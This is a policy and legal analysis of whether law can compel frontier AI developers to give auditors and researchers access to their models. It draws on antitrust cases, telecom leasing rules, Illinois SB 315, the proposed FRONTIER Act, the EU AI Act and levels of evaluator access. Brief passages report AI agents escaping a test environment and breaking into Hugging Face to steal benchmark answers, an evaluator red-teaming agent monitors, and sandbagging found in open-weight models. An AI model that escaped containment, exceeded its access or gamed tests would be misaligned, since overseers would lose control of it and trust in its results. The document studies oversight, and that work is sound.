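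The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made it much harder to compel access through antitrust law. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its local network in New York with competitors. The competitors placed orders through Verizon's system, and in late 1999 many went unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

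The Court rejected the claim. Justice Scalia wrote that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, and that it makes judges act as planners who set prices and terms. He distinguished an earlier case in which the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable joint ticket with the fourth, and had refused to sell its rival tickets even at the retail price. Otter Tail, likewise, already carried power for other customers. Verizon, by contrast, had never voluntarily leased out the parts of its network and did not sell them to the public.

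In *Trinko*, the Court said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or repudiate it. It added that the doctrine has no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read the decision as barring every antitrust claim to access. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Court for trusting monopolists' decisions about whom to serve. Guggenberger argues for reviving the doctrine against online platforms and points to bipartisan support, including two congressional reports from 2020. That support may lead to legislation, but it does not make a lawsuit under present law more likely to succeed.

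Windsurf's complaint resembles the Aspen case because Anthropic ended a service it had chosen to sell. Windsurf would still have had to prove that Anthropic held a monopoly. An auditor's claim is weaker than Windsurf's on almost every point.

### An auditor under the four-part test

The monopoly argument is hard to apply to frontier AI because it requires a monopolist. Courts rarely accept a single brand as a market, since every company is the only maker of its own product. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to count as a monopolist just because only it can give an auditor full access to a closed Claude model. If the market is frontier models in general, the largest developer has about 40 per cent of business spending, and American courts usually look for a share well over half.

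An auditor has a stronger case than MCI did that the facility is impossible to duplicate. Few auditors could afford to train a frontier model, and one that could would gain nothing from it, because its own model would behave differently from the one it was supposed to judge. But the test requires that a competitor be unable to duplicate the facility, and an auditor is not a competitor.

An auditor that does not compete with the developer cannot prove a denial of use, because the Sherman Act protects competition. When Otter Tail refused to carry power, households lost the chance of another supplier. If a developer turns away METR, the evaluation organisation, the developer's customers have as many models to choose from as before. The public may be less safe, but antitrust law does not address that harm. This would change if the developer sold audits of its own model, because an outside auditor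 would then be a rival.

An auditor might also lack the right to sue, because private claimants must show an injury to their business or property. Three justices in the Verizon case would have dismissed the claim because the law firm's loss merely followed from its supplier's loss. An auditor could perhaps point to a lost fee, but the people who would suffer from a dangerous model have no such claim before they are harmed.

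Feasibility is the most open question. Otter Tail argued that it needed its lines for its own customers. The U.S. Department of Justice, in an account of the case, quotes the Court's finding that "no engineering factors" prevented access. Developers already give a few outsiders deep access, so they could hardly call it impossible. However, Guggenberger notes a later Seventh Circuit ruling that any legitimate business reason for refusing counts under this part of the test. A developer would say that wider access makes theft of the weights more likely. The court would have to weigh that risk against the value of an audit, and then supervise the access it ordered. In Verizon, the Court advised judges against that kind of work. The decision also weakens claims to something the owner sells to nobody, and developers do not normally sell a model's activations or a version not trained to refuse.

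If the leading developers agreed among themselves which auditors to recognise, an auditor they shut out would probably have a stronger claim than it would against any one of them. In the Verizon decision, the Court set *Terminal Railroad* apart because the railways there had combined. A judge could order them to admit outsiders on the same terms as members, without setting a price.

### The warning from telephone networks

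A legislature can impose by statute a duty to grant access that antitrust courts will not impose, as Congress did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law is also the main cautionary example for anyone drafting an access rule. The old Bell companies still owned almost every line into American homes, and a newcomer could not win enough customers to justify laying its own. Congress therefore let newcomers lease parts of the Bells' networks, which the Act called unbundled network elements, and use them to compete for the Bells' customers.

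The first dispute was over price. The Act required "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. The FCC took this to mean prices based on long-run incremental cost, which is roughly what an efficient company would spend to provide the same element with current technology. If a Bell company had spent $1,200 on a line that would cost $800 to build today, the FCC's method based the rent on the $800. The Bells complained they would never recover their money, while the newcomers said a rent based on the $1,200 would make them pay for the Bells' past inefficiency. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's method in 2002, six years after the Act.

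The companies also fought over what the Bells had to lease. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), who both held senior posts at the FCC around 2000, describe this fight in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*. The FCC wrote broad leasing rules in 1996, 1999 and 2003. Each time, the courts struck down important parts because the FCC had not shown that the benefits of so much sharing outweighed the drawbacks. One court dismissed the result as "completely synthetic competition". In 2005 the FCC ended the newcomers' right to lease switches, which had mattered most to them because it let them serve ordinary households with no equipment of their own.

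By then the Bells were losing customers to cable and mobile companies, which had built their own networks. Nearly all American households had a landline in 1996, but the share later fell to about a quarter. Nuechterlein and Shelanski conclude that the leasing rules caused a great deal of litigation and uncertainty, reduced everyone's incentive to invest, and did very little for competition.

Their evidence is better on competition than on investment. Mobile phones would have displaced copper lines under any leasing rules, so the decline of the landline does not show how much more the Bells would have built without the rules. Supporters of leasing expected newcomers to rent at first and build their own networks once they had enough customers. Few newcomers became lasting rivals, but the courts were cutting back the rules for most of the period, so the theory is hard to test.

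Nuechterlein and Shelanski count at least one access rule as a success, the duty to let customers keep their telephone numbers when they change company. The rule required some changes to the networks, but it made switching much easier, and anyone could tell whether a company had complied.

How far the warning applies to AI depends on who gets access. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and expects to earn $1.5 billion from it after running costs, a profit of $500 million. If the law lets resellers lease the model at cost and they take 40 per cent of the business, the developer earns $900 million and loses $100 million, so it would have done better not to train the model. If the law instead requires an audit that costs $10 million in computing power and staff time, the profit falls to $490 million and the model is still well worth training.

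Auditors do not compete with developers for customers, so the strongest objection to forced sharing mostly does not apply to them. An audit can still reduce a developer's sales if it finds something alarming, but that loss comes from problems in the model itself, and the risk of it gives a careful developer a reason to invest in safety. The objection does apply to anyone who wants access in order to compete, so it would apply in full to a rule that admitted rival developers as "researchers".

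The practical side of the warning does apply to auditors. Verizon had to design new systems before competitors could place an order, and the failure of one of those systems led to the dispute. A developer that has never let outsiders examine a model's activations would also have to build systems that allow it, and the law would have to describe a service that nobody yet sells.

### Inspection as the better reason

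If four companies ran power lines into the same town, the town could bargain with each of them, and the case for compelling any one to carry its power would be weak. An auditor who has to find out whether a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon has no substitute for examining that model, however many competitors it has. Having more developers only adds to the number of models to examine.

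This reason is not enough on its own, because every company's private papers are unique and that does not entitle strangers to read them. Justifying compelled access also requires a serious risk to people outside the company and some reason to think the company will not reveal enough voluntarily. Customers can partly protect themselves by refusing to buy a model that has not been independently examined. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model's help may never have been customers, so the developer has less reason to consider them.

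Competition weakens the case for treating developers like utilities, but it may strengthen the case for opening their models to inspection. Vipra and Korinek point out that developers under pressure from rivals may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a monopolist might take more account of the harm it could cause.

Governments already inspect companies in competitive industries for this kind of reason. The United States has thousands of banks, and examiners still review each one's loans, because inspecting one bank doesn't show whether another has bad loans. Companies listed on a stock exchange must have independent auditors check their accounts, however many rivals they have. Vipra and Korinek draw on bank regulation when they suggest that developers should have to disclose basic facts about their models, test results and safety precautions. They also suggest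 giving researchers access on more permissive terms than commercial users get. They would vary these duties with both market concentration and risk, but risk alone is enough for the comparison with banks to hold.

A right of inspection would have to be drafted differently throughout from a duty to serve. The right belongs to people with a task to perform, whereas a carrier has to take any eligible customer. It applies to models dangerous enough to need examining, including unreleased ones, and does not require proof that the developer dominates a market. FERC's comparability rule judged fair treatment by the service a utility gave its own power sales, whereas an auditor needs to see what the developer's own safety testers see.

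The monopoly argument does not support access for everyone who wants it. A researcher testing a new method of reading activations can often start with an open-weight model, and needs a particular closed model only to learn whether the method works there too. A researcher who only wants to use the newest model may do just as well with a strong competing one, and would have to rely on a neutrality rule like the Vanderbilt draft instead.

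A legislature that wanted to help both auditors and customers could write two separate duties. It could base a neutrality duty on evidence of market power and let it lapse if that power disappeared. An inspection duty would be based on evidence of what a model can do and would last as long as the model was dangerous.

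## Choosing the legal instrument and staying within constitutional limits

A legislature can open frontier models to outsiders in one of three ways. It can require developers to serve any qualified outsider, as Order No. 888 does for owners of power lines. It can require each developer to undergo an outside audit, or let a regulator examine the models itself. Or it can rely on developers to keep a voluntary agreement.

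Almost all the measures that governments have adopted or proposed for frontier models either require an audit or rely on developers' promises. Those that require an audit differ widely in what the auditor may see.

### Illinois: checking developers against their own promises

The first American state laws on frontier models, in California and New York, rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes them this way and treats outside verification as the new element in Illinois.

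Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large frontier developers" are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it complies. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start on 1 January 2028.

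The auditor must receive "access to all materials reasonably necessary" for its task, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. What is necessary depends on that task, which is to check compliance. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. The auditor can check that promise by reading the test logs and the minutes of the release decision, without querying the model. A developer could argue that new tests are not necessary to establish whether the old ones took place. The auditor would answer that it cannot trust the logs until it has repeated some of the tests. The Act does not settle which of them is right, and the word "materials" does not naturally describe a running model.

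The technology trade association NetChoice made the main case against the audit in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). The Act requires audits that follow generally accepted standards, but NetChoice argued that nobody has written such standards for frontier safety and nobody certifies the auditors, so developers could be penalized for failing to buy a service that does not exist. It wanted Illinois to drop the audit, or at least commission a study first. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which supports outside assessment, concedes part of this in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calling it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

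But standards can follow a mandate. Congress required independent audits of listed companies' accounts in the 1930s, and the accountants' professional body did not adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. Some early audits were poor. In 1938 investigators found that a drug company, McKesson & Robbins, had reported millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist, and that its auditors had never checked the warehouses. The profession tightened its procedures after that scandal. Illinois has also chosen the easier kind of audit, which compares a company's conduct with its written promises and so does not require an agreed measure of safety.

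Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act expressly bars private lawsuits. So an auditor that a developer has kept waiting cannot sue the developer under the Act, and neither can a researcher.

### The FRONTIER Act: judging whether the promises are good enough

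A broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is before Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties. It has not become law, and *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists no action after it was referred to two House committees that same day. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor was pressing for a committee vote in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

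The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. To count as "large," a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that earns $200 million a year and has spent $3 billion would therefore need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A software company that earned $600 million last year and spent $400 million on its only frontier model would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

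The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This limit is strange because the same clause requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold ought to fall.

Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the framework and precautions are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have to report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and its work would cover models the developer uses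 only internally.

This is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its word, so NetChoice's objection is stronger here. The bill would partly address it by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, and by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the first licence goes to an IVO with room for a client. A drafter worried about a shortage of auditors could copy that trigger.

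Section 5(e) gives the IVO "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems", along with any other information it reasonably needs. This is wider than the Illinois clause because it includes people and systems, but it does not mention the model or its weights. Section 9, which limits state laws, does name them, together with training data, source code and evaluation results. A developer could argue that the drafters knew how to write "model weights" and chose not to in section 5(e). The IVO could reply that a model is plainly a system, and that nobody can judge precautions without testing them. Repeating section 9's list in section 5(e) would prevent this dispute.

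The two kinds of auditor would also work under different security conditions. For the annual compliance audit, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For the IVO, the conditions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". This wording omits cybersecurity. A developer could probably still protect its weights, since they are trade secrets, but it might have trouble justifying a precaution against hackers that doesn't itself protect confidential information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the government would at least learn of an unreasonable condition.

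The developer may redact the public version of an IVO's report only as much as reasonably necessary, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and the report must include an explanation of each type of redaction. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the full text. Federal and state law officers can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think is too broad.

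A very large developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of refusal could cost $30 million, which a company with billions in revenue might well choose to pay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the stronger threat.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Whether it would reach them is less certain than the sponsors intend, because Illinois could argue that duties it enacted before Congress acted are not "new." The clause would almost certainly block a later state law requiring developers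 to open their models to researchers for safety evaluations. A state neutrality law for application builders, such as the Vanderbilt draft, might survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Europe: a regulator with its own right to examine models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the regulator the power to examine models. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission may demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model. The Commission may appoint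 independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to evaluate models and fine their developers followed on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With €20 billion in turnover, a developer could be fined up to €600 million. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, a refusal would have to last nearly two years to cost about as much.

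Article 92 gives the Commission the clearest legal right now in force to examine a closed model. Outside experts get access only if the Commission appoints them, and only for the duration of the evaluation.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further towards giving outsiders access. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and those that don't must show this in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

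Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds no evaluator. They also agree to give a number of independent evaluators free access after release, to publish the criteria for choosing them, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. The Code describes how deep this access must be only in words such as "appropriate".

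### The White House Accord

The US government's own instrument is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, which are internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the third layer, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended.

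That clause gives no one a right to see anything. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the agreement morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points to a vague reference to future laws, which leaves open the possibility of stricter federal regulation.

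The original text had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aim to have board committees review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and then show that auditor only documents.

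An earlier executive order, dated 2 June 2026, set up a government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) stresses that this review is also voluntary.

The advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The Accord should produce six auditors within about three months of its signing, while Illinois allowed developers nearly 18 months. The agreement may also give auditors practice before the law depends on them. But it lets the owner decide how much access to offer, a weakness FERC also found in utilities' voluntary tariffs before 1996.

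### Do safety researchers have a right to an endpoint?

None of these American measures gives safety researchers in general a right to use a model, even through an ordinary endpoint. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act provide access for organisations that the developer has hired, and the Accord does the same without legal force. A university researcher who wants to test Claude or GPT still depends on the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the account.

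Both American statutes remove one possible excuse for refusing researchers access. Each requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, and a developer might fear that lending an unreleased model to a researcher counts as deployment. Illinois doesn't count access as deployment if it is mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The federal bill has the same exclusion for developing and evaluating, but not for researching. Someone who studies a model would probably be evaluating it, but someone who borrows it to speed up other safety work would not, so the federal wording could discourage developers from lending models for that work.

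The European Code comes closest to creating a right of access, because it requires companies to publish criteria for independent evaluators who apply. But it binds only the companies that signed it, and they choose among the applicants. The access is also for evaluating systemic risk, so the Code doesn't help a researcher who wants to use the newest model as a tool.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty to serve qualified researchers in a neighbouring field. It requires very large online platforms to give data to researchers who study systemic risks. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it cannot turn the researcher away. Article 40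 would be a better starting text than any of the audit laws for extending Order No. 888's logic to AI researchers. It would still need a new definition of the service, because a working model is much harder to hand over than a fixed set of data.

### How FERC's power survived in court

Any of these duties could be challenged in court, and the challenges to Order No. 888 give some idea of how that would go. Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State, and the city of Dalton, Georgia, argued that FERC had no power to order general open access. The Supreme Court had recognised in *Otter Tail* that FERC's predecessor could not order utilities to carry other companies' power. Congress had then added section 211, which allows such orders case by case. They argued that Congress would have had no reason to do this if FERC could already open every line at once.

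The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in 2000. It followed its 1987 decision on gas pipelines, which allowed a general access order as a remedy for undue discrimination. Sections 205 and 206 were ambiguous, so under the *Chevron* doctrine the court had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable.

The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain precedent, so Order No. 888 is safe. A new rule that read an old statute as creating a duty to give outsiders access to AI models would be much less safe. Section 205 forbids undue discrimination by utilities, but no federal law forbids AI developers to discriminate unduly among outsiders. Mandating access therefore requires a new statute, which should state the duty outright instead of leaving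 an agency to infer it.

Puget also complained that nobody had accused it of anything. The D.C. Circuit held that FERC's evidence about the industry as a whole was enough to support a general rule, because the agency's factual conclusions were reasonable and owners with unusual circumstances could still ask for relief. The court said the order shifted the burden from customers, who previously had to show why they needed access, to owners, who now had to show why they should be excused. An AI statute could likewise make access the normal rule and include a procedure for exemptions.

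The Supreme Court took up a narrower dispute in *New York v. FERC* (2002). New York argued that FERC could regulate transmission only when it served wholesale trade. Enron, then a large power trader, argued that FERC should also have covered the transmission that utilities sell to households in one package with the power. The Court unanimously rejected New York's argument, because the statute covers interstate transmission without limiting it to wholesale. By six votes to three, it also let FERC leave the packaged transmission out of its rules. The first ruling shows that a plainly worded grant of power can help a regulator defend its rules in court. The second gives some support to a drafter who wants to begin with a few developers or the most dangerous models, because the Court let FERC address part of an industry's problem without addressing all of it.

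### Property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Puget and the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group, argued that Order No. 888 did this by introducing pricing methods that deprived owners of their investment, and by letting competitors use the lines, which they said amounted to a permanent physical occupation.

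The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether open access takes property. It reasoned that a federal taking is lawful if the owner can obtain fair payment, so both claims depended on whether FERC's cost-based rates paid owners enough. An owner that thought the rates were too low could seek compensation from the Court of Federal Claims, but could not use that claim to stop the order.

An AI developer would start with a somewhat stronger takings claim than Puget, because a utility receives a fee for carrying a rival's power, while under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act the developer pays the auditor. The usual reply is that an audit is an ordinary cost of regulation, like preparing annual accounts. The audit in the earlier example reduced a $500 million profit by $10 million, and courts rarely find a taking in a loss of 2 per cent. That reply becomes weaker as access grows, because a rule that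 made developers run unlimited experiments for researchers at no charge would use computing power they could have sold. Paying developers a reasonable fee would be the simplest protection against a takings claim.

Physical entry raises a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It added that health and safety inspections would generally be lawful, particularly where the government makes them a condition of a permit or registration. Auditors checking for catastrophic risk resemble safety inspectors, so requiring a developer to admit them is less likely to be a taking than requiring it to admit academics pursuing their own research, who are more like the union organisers.

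A statute can reduce that risk in two ways. First, it can give researchers access through an endpoint instead of on the developer's premises, which avoids physical entry. A developer that already sells endpoint access to the public would find it hard to argue that one more user is an invasion. Second, it can make inspections a condition of registration. The FRONTIER Act already forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but it does not make access a condition of that filing.

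### Trade secrets

A developer's best constitutional argument probably concerns its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use its safety data to assess competitors' products and release some of it to the public. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, but said that whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised confidentiality, so using or publishing data from those years could require compensation. Using or publishing later data was not a taking, because Monsanto had known the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

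A developer would say that its weights and training methods are worth far more than pesticide data, and that a leak would destroy their value. It could add that selling software is not a privilege the government grants. The Supreme Court gave this second argument some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it refused to treat the sale of raisins as a special government benefit. But the Court also distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A statute limited to models that could help cause mass casualties is closer to the pesticide case, and its drafter should include evidence of the hazard in the findings.

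The better reply is that an audit need not reveal anything to the public. Monsanto objected to disclosure and to its competitors benefiting from it, whereas an auditor bound to confidentiality keeps the secret. In 2002, a federal appeals court found a taking where Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to hand over the ingredients of each brand and reserved the power to publish them. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act allows redactions and exempts IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests.

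Under *Monsanto*, developers could also claim compensation if a statute promised secrecy in 2027 and Congress decided in 2030 to publish the reports they had submitted in between. Drafters who might want wider publication should say so in the original statute.

Requiring publication also raises a free-speech question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and similar content. A developer might object on the same grounds to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. That objection would be much weaker against a private inspection, which does not make the developer speak to the public.

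### Warrantless inspection

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant if an employer refused them entry. They could get one without evidence that the employer had broken the law if they showed that they were following a neutral inspection plan.

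*New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed warrantless searches of closely regulated businesses if the searches serve a substantial public interest, the regulatory scheme needs them to work, and the statute limits who may search, when and for what. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, even though governments have regulated them for centuries. Adding frontier AI would be difficult because its first audit law dates only from 2026.

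A government that uses private auditors may still face Fourth Amendment challenges, even though the amendment restrains only the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or encouraged them. A developer could argue that an audit is also a government search if the law compels the auditor's access.

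The safer course is to give the developer a chance to object before it has to comply. *Patel* struck down a Los Angeles ordinance because a hotel owner who refused to show the guest register could be arrested on the spot, before a neutral decision-maker could review whether the demand was lawful. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act are better, since an attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty. But the federal bill's penalties could build up at $1 million a day while the judge considered the case. A drafter could let the developer seek a ruling within a few days and, until the ruling, suspend the penalty and require the developer to preserve the model and its records.

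## Defining what the developer must provide

A customer who reserves 100 megawatts between two points on the grid knows what will arrive, but "access to the model" is much less definite. A developer could provide access by opening an ordinary account for the auditor or by lending an unreleased version with every filter off, and a judge would have trouble saying which the law required.

METR's *Updates*, the evaluator's list of its work, shows how much the access a developer must provide can vary. In 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, for which it needed the models. It also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, which required documents and answers from staff. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The access needed for one of these jobs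 would not have been enough for either of the others.

A rule has to list what the auditor gets, because the usual labels for access are ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for access to some of a model's internal values. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses it for access to server logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, without any internal values. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026), it means knowing the organisation that uses the model, even if the model itself is completely opaque. A developer required to give "grey-box access" could therefore hand over only logs and cite a published definition in its defence.

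### Which model, and in what condition

Anyone can examine an open-weight model without an access rule. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without any company's involvement. For closed models, the drafter has to decide whether the rule should cover only those on sale or also those that a developer is about to release or uses only internally.

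A rule that covered only released models would have missed part of a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The models involved included an unreleased research prototype, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

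METR proposed that investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The actual investigation was much smaller. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model. Developers can open internal models to outsiders when they want to. The Decoder notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did so for a METR report in May 2026.

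The auditor also needs access to the chosen model with its safeguards on, to learn what a member of the public could get out of it, and with them off, to learn what it could do for someone who defeats the safeguards or steals the weights. The rules need to define "off", because switching off the classifiers still leaves the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The auditor therefore needs the helpful-only version too.

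METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also supplied a guide to the software that runs the model as an agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This list is more precise than anything in the Illinois Act or the FRONTIER Act.

Developers tend to lift safeguards one subject at a time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports OpenAI's plan to give vetted organisations model versions with fewer safeguards for work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An auditor testing whether a model can speed up AI research would gain nothing from that programme, so the rule should name the safeguards the developer must lift.

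The rules also have to cover changes to the version being audited, or the developer may release something the auditor never tested. This happened with GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, could not properly test the final configuration. The rules should let the developer repair what the auditor finds during an audit, and give the auditor time to test the repairs.

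### Three levels of access

Developers and researchers had been working for several years on ways to open closed models before anyone proposed a mandate. The general method is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and outsiders work on the model through a controlled interface. Shevlane proposed it in 2022. A year later, Bucknall and Trager asked what kinds of access different researchers needed in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

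Charnock and colleagues turned this work into a menu in January 2026. They describe three levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it before release, with filters on or off; use helpful-only versions and versions from earlier in training; read its reasoning | Sensitive topics in the training data, the standing instructions, the tools the model can use, brief statements about internal tests, the design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
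| 2 | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data; change how it selects words; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Configuration of tools and data sources, settings in use, methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Read and alter its internal values; retrain it towards any goal; test the filters separately | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

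They suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for a significant jump in ability, and level 3 when the release decision depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards in the European Code of Practice: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods.

Charnock and colleagues base their case for level 1 mainly on the Code, which already requires signatories to let evaluators who monitor a released model use its least restricted versions and read its reasoning. They expect the same access before release to carry similar risks and costs. For level 2, they rely on precedent. OpenAI had let outsiders retrain some models on their own data and see log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety classifiers, with scores and known weaknesses.

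The evidence for level 3 comes from open-weight models, where researchers studying the internals have found harmful behaviour that questioning did not reveal, and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

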